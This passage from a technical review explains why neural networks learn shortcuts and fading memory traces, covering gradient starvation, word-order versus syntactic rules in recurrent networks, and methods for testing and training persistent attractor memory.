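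Their theory covers a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's strength in the input and μ is half the distance between the two class averages, in standard deviations. A feature that predicts the class correctly 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is correct 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less accurate feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as strong as the other. A feature that is correct only 60% of the time would need to be about five times as strong as the 90% feature. The derivation uses several approximations, so these thresholds are rough.

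### When learning stops too early

Gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), is one explanation for why the better feature goes unlearned. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which makes an example's effect on the gradient proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. With two classes, p starts near 0.5. If the easy feature alone raises p to 0.982, the example's effect shrinks from 0.5 to 0.018. Every other feature in that example then receives this weaker signal, including those the network hasn't learned yet.

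Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proved in *Gradient Starvation* that, in a simplified network with two coupled features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. They also trained networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. The digits' colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. Networks with standard training scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. Networks given the same digits in grey scored 73.0% on the test data.

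Colour was easier to learn than shape, but it was also the better predictor during training, because the wrong labels limited shape to 75% accuracy. The low test score alone is therefore weak evidence of starvation. An experiment with a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming too confident, gives better evidence. With the penalty, the network learned shape as well as colour, and the test score rose to 68.4%. Pezeshki and colleagues used the test condition to tune the penalty, so the exact score is optimistic.

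The earlier two-unit memory network can also stop learning too early under the exact gradient if a strong output connection removes the error before the self-connection has grown much.

### Is the preference inevitable?

Hermann and colleagues call the bias towards shortcuts an inevitable consequence of nonlinear networks. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) support part of this claim in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random samples of data, prioritises a shortcut when the core rule is whether two inputs differ. The shortcut is useful from the start of training, while neither of those inputs helps on its own.

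Other recent studies suggest that the strength of the preference depends a lot on how the network is built and trained. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, link the preference for simple functions to ReLU units. For several shortcut-learning tasks, they trained replacements that worked better than ReLUs, but on image tasks the best replacements were almost identical to ReLUs.

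The choice of optimiser can also affect how much a network relies on spurious features. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) describes networks trained on a simple spurious feature and a complex core one. Those trained with SGD relied heavily on the spurious feature, while those trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, used more of the core feature. However, Pezeshki and colleagues had found that switching to Adam made no difference in a small two-dimensional example, so Adam does not always help.

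*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large learning rates reduce reliance on spurious features, whereas in 2020 Geirhos and colleagues associated them with learning simple patterns that many examples share. In the 2025 paper's coloured-digit experiments, large updates interrupted the growing reliance on colour, presumably because some digits had a colour that indicated the wrong answer. This can happen only if the training data contain examples where the spurious feature gives the wrong answer. The star-and-moon pictures included no such examples, and neither does a memory task with one fixed delay.

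More data also helps only if the shortcut sometimes fails in training. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a trade-off between a rule's complexity and how well it predicts the data. Suppose a shortcut is right 95% of the time, and a perfect rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the perfect rule gives the shorter total description after about 3,500 examples. If the shortcut makes no errors in training, its description stays shorter however many examples there are.

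### Which word moves to the front?

A recurrent network can also learn the wrong rule without using an irrelevant part of the input. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, English moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front, which gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A rule that moves the first auxiliary would give "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Both rules produce the same question from a sentence such as "The dog will bark".

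In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained 1,200 recurrent networks on questions for which both rules gave the right answer. They also trained the networks to copy sentences, including ones like the sentence about the swimming dog, so the networks had already seen that kind of sentence. Each network had one recurrent part that read the sentence and another that wrote the output. Some also had attention, which let the second part use the first part's earlier states. McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on questions for which the two rules give different answers.

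Their follow-up, *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), compared location-based attention, which selects input positions without using their content, with content-based attention, which does use it. The table gives the percentage of test questions that began with the main auxiliary, as the syntactic rule requires. Each figure is the median of 100 training runs.

| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
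|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

The GRU with location-based attention and the simple network with content-based attention favoured the syntactic rule. The simple network with location-based attention was almost evenly split, choosing the first auxiliary 45% of the time. All the others favoured word order. Results also varied with the random seed, from 17% to 90% for the simple network with content-based attention.

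A network can choose the right first word of a question without having learned English syntax. In the 2018 study, the best architecture got only about 13% of the difficult questions entirely right. The follow-up added a second task, changing past-tense verbs to the present, where a verb could agree with either its subject or the nearest noun. The standard recurrent architectures that passed the ordinary test overwhelmingly favoured the nearest noun and got the main verb right in at most 4% of the sentences where the two rules disagree. Only a network whose connections followed the correct grammatical tree of each sentence favoured syntax on both tasks, scoring 99% on questions and 94% on verbs. When every sentence was given the same generic branching pattern, those scores fell to 5% and 7%.

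The hidden state seems to be part of the explanation. A GRU keeps its values between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's memory values can keep growing, which makes it easier for the LSTM to count words and so track their position. Removing the limit from the GRU with location-based attention cut its syntactic choices from 78% to 54%. Adding a limit to the corresponding LSTM raised its syntactic choices from 5% to 43%. Changing how the hidden state behaves can therefore affect which rule a network learns from the same data.

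The networks that followed word order had the information they needed. In the 2018 study, a linear classifier could identify the main auxiliary from the final state of LSTMs and of GRUs without attention, although both usually moved the first auxiliary. When McCoy and colleagues later trained GRUs without attention on questions that distinguished the rules, the networks chose the right first word every time.

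Later work has mostly used transformers. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) tested five training objectives and found that only language modelling consistently led to the syntactic rule. Different parts of the same trained network followed different rules, and the competing parts disappeared when training included examples that distinguished between the rules. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that the variety of the training data affects whether networks memorise examples, settle on a rule or remain unstable.

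DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, gave transformers and recurrent networks a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. A stack suits nested clauses because the network can store the outer clause while it processes the inner one. One of their models produced 32% of the difficult questions entirely correctly, compared with 0% for typical earlier networks. Transformers with a stack that can follow several possible parses at once generalised best overall. These results revise the 2020 conclusion that a network needs the correct grammatical trees, but 32% is still far from reliable.

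### The right input, the wrong computation

In each of these cases, more than one solution fits the training data, and the ordinary test uses the same kind of data. In the 2018 study, five of the six architectures reproduced over 94% of ordinary test sentences exactly, but it was impossible to tell from that score which rule they would follow on the difficult sentences.

The solutions go wrong in different ways, though. The star-and-moon network uses a part of the input that it should ignore. The decaying memory unit and the persistent unit both use the cue, as intended, and on five-step trials they compute the same output from the same input. Dividing the input into core and spurious parts therefore couldn't distinguish them, and scrambling the cue, as Shah and colleagues scrambled their features, would make both fail. The impulses that Brownell describes are similar, because the starting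 digit does determine the next one.

One could still call the fading trace a spurious feature by treating the hidden state as the readout's input. During training, the size of the trace at the time of the report always matches the right answer, but at a longer delay it no longer does. This view also fits the language models that failed when their states became unfamiliar. However, the network produces those states itself, and they change whenever its recurrent weights change. Photos of cows on beaches can be added directly to a dataset, but the readout will receive a steady trace only if the recurrent weights produce one.

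Recurrent networks can take both kinds of shortcut. The driving network that copied its own previous action was recurrent, but its shortcut was a feature shortcut, since it relied on a misleading input.

### What rebalancing can fix

Changing the mix of training examples can remove the attraction of a spurious feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a simple linear classifier. Let β_c and β_s be the strengths of the core and spurious features, and α the proportion of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the right answer. The spurious feature dominates when

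β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

Suppose the spurious feature is three times as strong as the core one, with β_c = 1. If the spurious feature matches the answer 90% of the time, the left side is 2.4 and the spurious feature dominates. At 60%, the left side is 0.6, so the core feature dominates. At 50%, it is zero, so the spurious feature has no effect.

The condition describes the start of learning better than the end. When the weights start at zero, the first update to each feature's weight is proportional to that feature's side of the inequality. But the core feature in this example is always right, so a linear classifier trained for long enough would come to rely on it anyway.

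Rebalancing the data does not help in a memory task with one fixed delay, because a network that amplifies a decaying trace of the cue answers every trial correctly even if all cues appear equally often. Ruling out this shortcut requires a different kind of trial, such as one with a longer delay. In the two-unit network, where w is the self-connection and v is the connection to the output, zero error after both five and ten steps of decay requires vw⁵ = 1 and vw¹⁰ = 1. With positive weights, only the persistent solution, w = v = 1, satisfies both.

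A local rule can fail even when training includes both five-step and ten-step trials. The one-step gradient for the self-connection w is zero whatever the delay, so training on equal numbers of each leaves w at 0.8 and can only find a compromise for v. The best value of v is 3.66, which gives outputs of 1.20 after five steps and 0.39 after ten. Gradient starvation is easier to repair, because an example that contradicts the shortcut restores the missing gradient. The longer trials contradict the shortcut in this network too, but the rule never uses their error to adjust w.

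### Simple in what sense?

Explanations of feature shortcuts often say that training prefers simple solutions, but they do not all mean the same thing by "simple". *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several things that can count as simple, including features that vary slowly across the input, features that a linear classifier can read from an untrained network, and functions with a short description.

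Shah and colleagues' measure cannot rank the two memory units, since both compute the same linear function at the training delay. Ranking them by weight size sometimes favours the attractor. In Qian and Pehlevan's recall task, for example, a persistent mode needs much smaller weights than a fading one at long delays. Availability favours the fading mode, because an untrained network already contains fading traces but usually has no persistent state. In question formation, *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* suggests that models often learn the syntactic rule because a grammar with nested phrases describes the data more simply than one based on word order.

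DuSell and Cotterell point out that simplicity depends on how the learner represents its solutions. A stack makes nested clauses easier to represent, and a unit whose self-connection starts near 1 needs little change to hold a value. The claim that training finds the simplest solution therefore predicts little about a recurrent network until someone specifies whether "simple" means small weights or a small change from the untrained network.

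## How can the two solutions be told apart, and the robust one trained?

The simplest way to tell a fading trace from a lasting memory is to score the network late in a free run, as Brownell's long regime did. Passing a longer run is stronger evidence of a lasting memory. If noise hides any loss below 5%, a transient with a time constant longer than about 1,000 steps will pass a free run of 50 steps. The drifting networks that Ghazizadeh and Ching trained kept their digit for up to twice the original delay, so they could have passed for attractors in a test of that length.

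The readout has to stay fixed during the test, because refitting it at every delay would change its gain to compensate for the fading and so hide it. In the one-unit example with a = 0.8, a refitted readout would still give the right output, with a gain of 3.05 after five steps and 9.31 after ten.

Testing the whole task at delays absent from training covers the response as well as the memory, so it is closer to what users of a network care about. But it also makes a failure harder to interpret, because the memory may have faded, or the network may have held it and mistimed the response, as may have happened in Piwek and colleagues' fixed-delay networks.

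### Passing one test and failing another

Longer runs and added noise can expose different faults. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 512 units to produce two cycles of a sine wave. They varied the size of the readout weights at the start of training, the strength of the starting recurrent weights, and whether training included noise. All the networks learned the two cycles, but they behaved differently afterwards:

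| Starting readout | Starting recurrent weights | Noise in training | Wave continues past two cycles | Wave survives noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Weak or strong | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large | Weak | No | Yes | No |
| Large | Strong | No | No | No |
| Large | Weak or strong | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The network in the second row would pass any free-run test that adds no noise. It has a real but tiny limit cycle, which its large readout magnifies into a wave of the right size. Modest noise in the units destroys the rotation. The network in the third row has no limit cycle. Its activity is chaotic, and training has adjusted the trajectory just enough to give the right output for as long as the target lasted.

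Adding noise can mislead too if it enters at only one place, as in Ghazizadeh and Ching's comparison, where it affected only the stimulus.

### Pushing the state

A more direct test is to briefly push the hidden state and compare the resulting activity with that of an undisturbed copy of the network. According to *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023), small pushes away from a continuous attractor die out, while activity on it persists.

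A test that measures only recovery from a push can favor a unit that loses its memory. Suppose a push adds 0.5 to each of the units from the earlier example. After ten steps, the decaying unit has lost 89% of the push, while the persistent unit still has all of it. The decaying unit recovers better because everything it holds decays, including the memory. A useful test therefore needs trials with different stored values. The effect of the push should disappear while the difference between the stored values remains.

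A recent study of planning shows why it is also important to measure a network's activity after a perturbation ends. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, trained networks to choose routes through a small maze where the reward at each place changed over time. In a maze with two routes of similar value, the network settled into a pattern of activity representing the whole of the better route. Weak stimulation of a place on the other route had no effect, but strong stimulation switched the pattern to that entire route, including its unstimulated steps. When the stimulation stopped, the network returned to its original pattern.

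Jensen and colleagues also built a network by hand to solve the same kind of problem, and it kept the new route after the stimulation ended. During the stimulation, both networks appeared to have two stable plans. Only their later behaviour showed that the trained network had a single stable fixed point. Jensen and colleagues suggest that having only one may help a planner avoid getting stuck on a worse route. The same property would be a fault in a memory that had to hold either of two items indefinitely.

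Inputs can also hold a state in place. When Jensen and colleagues set the hand-built network's reward input to zero, diffuse activity around the starting position replaced its plan. A push test on a memory network should therefore come after the input has ended. Otherwise, the state may return only because the input is still driving it.

The direction of the push also affects the result. Schuessler and colleagues tested networks that had learned to trace a circle with two outputs. In a network with large readout weights, a push along those weights sent the output far off course, but it soon returned to the correct wave. A push of the same size along the directions in which activity varied most permanently shifted the timing of the cycle. This shift is equivalent to drift along a continuous attractor, so it does not mean that the limit cycle is unstable.

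### Searching for fixed and slow points

It is also possible to look for resting states without running the task. With the input switched off, the squared distance that the state moves in one step is

E(h) = ‖F(h, 0) − h‖²

where F is the network's update rule. A numerical search starts from states that the network visited during trials and adjusts h to reduce E. If E reaches zero, h is a fixed point. If E gets stuck at a small positive value, h is a slow point, where the state drifts but does not stop. A fixed point may be unstable, like a ball balanced on a hilltop, so a second calculation has to check whether nearby states move towards it.

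In *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025) ran this search from 500 starting states, with 1,000 adjustments from each. The points they found depended on where the search started, and E often stayed above zero. An incomplete search can therefore miss an attractor, and searching alone is not always enough to distinguish a fixed point from a very slow point.

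In another experiment, Haputhanthri and colleagues avoided these problems by restricting the recurrent weights to rank 1, which reduces the network's dynamics to a single number whose speed they could calculate directly. The task was to remember two numbers between 0 and 1 and give their sum at the end of the trial. Ninety-seven of the 100 networks learned it, by developing a nearly flat region between 0 and 2 where the stored value barely drifted. Test accuracy rose with the length of the flat region (average rank correlation 0.87) but had no clear relation to the number of fixed points, and at least half of the trained networks had only one fixed point.

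Comparing how far the state drifts during the delay with the distance between stored values is a better test of memory for a graded quantity than counting fixed points, which would have wrongly ruled out such memory in most of these networks. Ságodi and colleagues similarly relate a trained network's distance from a true continuous attractor to its ability to generalise.

Some robust networks don't rely on slow points either. Laje and Buonomano (2012), in *Complexity without chaos*, started with chaotic networks of 800 units, in which small differences between two runs grew exponentially at about 7.1 per second. A difference that stayed small enough to keep growing at that rate would increase more than a millionfold in two seconds. They recorded the path the activity took after an input pulse, then trained the recurrent weights to reproduce that two-second path from different starting states.

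After training, the average growth rate on that path was close to zero, and the networks followed it accurately despite changed starting states and moderate noise. After the two seconds, the activity diverged again. Eight of ten networks became chaotic and the other two entered limit cycles. These networks would fail a long free run, but they are robust enough for a two-second movement. By training the recurrent weights this way, Laje and Buonomano also made the longest delay a readout could time about five times longer.

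### Training on more than one delay

The simplest way to train a persistent memory is to make the shortcut fail during training. Mixing five-step and ten-step trials does this for the decaying unit, as it did for the two-unit network. The readout gain c must then satisfy both c·a⁵ = 1 and c·a¹⁰ = 1, which is possible only if a = 1.

Starting from a = 0.8, training with the exact gradient on both delays reached the persistent solution, a = 1, whether the gain started at 1 or 2. Training on five-step trials alone stopped at a = 0.993 when the gain started at 1 and at a = 0.87 when it started at 2.

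A one-step gradient benefits much less. In the single unit, its update for a is always c/a times its update for c, so both parameters stop changing when the contributions from the five-step and ten-step errors cancel. Starting from a = 0.8 and c = 1, training ends at a = 0.981 and c = 1.15, compared with a = 0.974 for five-step trials alone. The output is nearly right after five steps (1.05) and ten steps (0.95), but it is only 0.17 after 100 steps.

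Even with the exact gradient, training usually stops with some error left, so the range of delays determines how persistent the memory has to be. If errors of up to 5% are acceptable, the least persistent units that fit are:

| Training delays | Lowest acceptable a | Output after 20 steps | Output after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 0.905 | 0.23 | 0.0001 |
| 5 and 10 | 0.980 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
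| 5 and 50 | 0.998 | 1.02 | 0.85 |

Random delays therefore need to cover a wide range. Varying them only slightly leaves plenty of room for a fading trace.

In larger networks, the delays are only one of several influences on which solution training finds. Orhan and Ma (2019), in *A diverse range of factors affect the nature of neural representations underlying short-term memory*, trained networks on several memory tasks and found a spectrum of solutions, from nearly steady activity to sequences in which units are active in turn. Variable delays favoured steadier activity, but the solution also depended on the task and on the strength of the initial connections. Mixing delays therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will learn an attractor, but it removes one reason that training might produce a solution without one.

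The main drawback is that long delays are hard to learn. Kurtkaya and colleagues found that the highest workable learning rate falls steeply as the delay grows. A curriculum that starts with short delays and lengthens them can help. In the single unit, the gradient of the error after T steps with respect to a is proportional to the gain times T·a^(T−1). For a delay of 50 and a = 0.8, the factor T·a^(T−1) is 0.0009, so the exact gradient is almost zero. If training on five-step trials first raises a to 0.993, the factor becomes 35, about 40,000 times larger.

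The network can also learn the shortcut during the short stage. If the gain starts at 2 and the first stage leaves a at 0.87, the factor for 50-step trials is only 0.05. Using two or more short delays from the beginning would avoid this, because the first stage would then require a to approach 1.

Another option is to set a target at every step of the delay. This requires c·a = 1, c·a² = 1 and so on, which again leaves only a = 1, and it doesn't require longer trials. But it constrains the network only for as long as the targets last. More than half of Ghazizadeh and Ching's networks held their output constant through the delay but lost the digit in a longer free run. The method also can't be applied directly when the output must stay at zero until the response. In that case, a second readout could be trained to report the stored item throughout the delay.

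### Noise and the size of the readout

The size of the readout matters because it determines how much activity the network needs to produce its output. Schuessler and colleagues write the output as

z = ρ·‖c‖·‖h‖

where ‖c‖ is the length of the readout vector, ‖h‖ is the length of the activity vector, and ρ is the correlation between their directions. In their networks of 512 units, a small readout started with a length of about 0.04 and a large one with a length of about 1. If each unit's activity is about 1, then ‖h‖ is about 23. To produce an output of 1, a small readout needs ρ close to 1, so the network's main activity has to carry the output.

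With a large readout, the network can produce the same output by changing each unit's activity by only about 0.04. Without noise, training can stop there, which is how the fragile sine-wave networks arose. The decaying unit with a gain of 3.05 similarly amplifies a weak signal. Standard software uses large readouts by default, so a researcher who trains without noise on the default settings may get a fragile solution unintentionally.

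Noise during training removes these solutions because a large readout amplifies the noise, which raises the loss. The network then develops strong activity that noise cannot easily disrupt, mostly at right angles to the readout, and negative feedback that suppresses noise along the readout. Across five neuroscience tasks, networks trained with noise and large readouts had less noise along the readout than in random directions, while those with small readouts had more. A small readout is therefore safer when training has no noise, but it does not protect better against every disturbance.

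Training with noise and a large readout takes longer. In a simplified linear network, Schuessler and colleagues found that training quickly corrects the average output and then slowly reduces its noise. After s training steps, the variance of the output is

σ²/(3ησ²s + 1)^(1/3)

where σ² is the variance at the start of this slow phase and η is the learning rate. Halving the variance requires 3ησ²s = 7, while reducing it to a tenth requires 999, about 140 times as much training. If training stops when the average output looks right, most of the benefit of the noise may be missing.

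The amount and placement of the noise matter. Vastola and Rajan's linear networks learned to forget sooner when the noise was strong. In the one-unit example, noise during the delay penalises amplification at the readout but favours amplification at the input. It therefore discourages both forms of the shortcut only if something else limits the activity.

### Penalising change

Haputhanthri and colleagues encouraged memory more directly, by adding a penalty on how fast the hidden state changes:

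L = L_task + λ·(1/T)·Σₜ Σᵢ (hᵢ(t) − hᵢ(t−1))²

The inner sum covers a chosen group of units, usually half the network, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The remaining units can change quickly. Haputhanthri and colleagues call the method temporal consistency regularisation.

The penalty helped most when training started far from a solution. In one task, networks of 50 units received pulses on two channels and had to indicate which channel had delivered more. The starting recurrent weights were strong enough to make very large networks chaotic. After 30,000 passes of training with BPTT, 14 of 20 networks trained with the penalty had learned the task, compared with none of the 20 trained without it. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each update, also helped, but probably by removing the strong connections.

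Haputhanthri and colleagues attribute this to how BPTT learns memory tasks. Training often makes little progress for a long time, then improves suddenly when a region of slow points forms. Before that change, the weight updates are only weakly aligned with the direction of the final weights, and afterwards they are much better aligned. The penalty encourages slow points to form earlier. With more ordinary starting weights, its benefit was small, and once the slow region existed, a strong penalty often delayed further learning. It may also be harmful in tasks that need fast changes, such as producing a sine wave. Their comparisons measured how quickly and how often networks learned, so they are only indirect evidence that the penalty improves performance at new delays.

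The penalty can also be reduced without making the unit persistent. Over five steps, the squared changes in the decaying unit add up to 0.10, while those in the persistent unit are zero. But if the input is ten times weaker and the readout gain ten times larger, the decaying unit gives the same output and its penalty falls to 0.001. Keeping the readout gain small would prevent this.

An older method that Haputhanthri and colleagues also tested pushes some units' self-connections towards 1 and their other recurrent connections and biases towards 0, which makes each of these units similar to the persistent unit. Networks learned faster with this method than with the general penalty, but it needs units with adjustable self-connections and assumes that holding a value unchanged suits the task.

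The general penalty also has a local form. After a cue ends, the weight from unit j to unit i changes by

ΔWᵢⱼ = −λ·(hᵢ(t) − hᵢ(t−1))·hⱼ(t−1)

If unit i's activity falls from 1 to 0.9 while unit j is active, the connection strengthens, which helps sustain unit i's activity next time. If unit i's activity rises instead, the connection weakens. Unit j's activity and the change in unit i's activity are both available at the connection, and the rule needs no error signal from the task.

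This could supply what the one-step gradient lacked in the two-unit network, where the only error arrived at the output unit. For the self-connection w of the memory unit a, the rule gives

Δw = λ·(1 − w)·a(t−1)²

The update raises w when it is below 1, lowers it when it is above 1, and stops at 1. The one-step gradient can then set the output connection correctly. Neither update has to trace an error back through the delay.

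Haputhanthri and colleagues tested the local form in a network of 400 units with strong random connections. They presented 25 cues and applied the rule briefly after each one. After as few as 12 rounds, the network had a separate stable fixed point for each cue, and its activity stayed there long after the cue ended. So a local rule can build attractors from random weights, without a target for each unit.

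In the experiment, the network did not have to produce a particular output, and it moved from one stored state to another only when a new cue drove it there. The rule preserves whatever state a cue leaves, which is enough for recognising a cue but not for a task in which the network has to change its state by itself. It is also unclear what would stop prolonged training from shrinking all the weights to zero, since a silent network never changes and so has no penalty. Haputhanthri and colleagues suggest adding noise or varying the strength of the penalty over time. They did not test whether the local form, combined with an error-driven rule such as RFLO, can learn a task that needs a lasting state.
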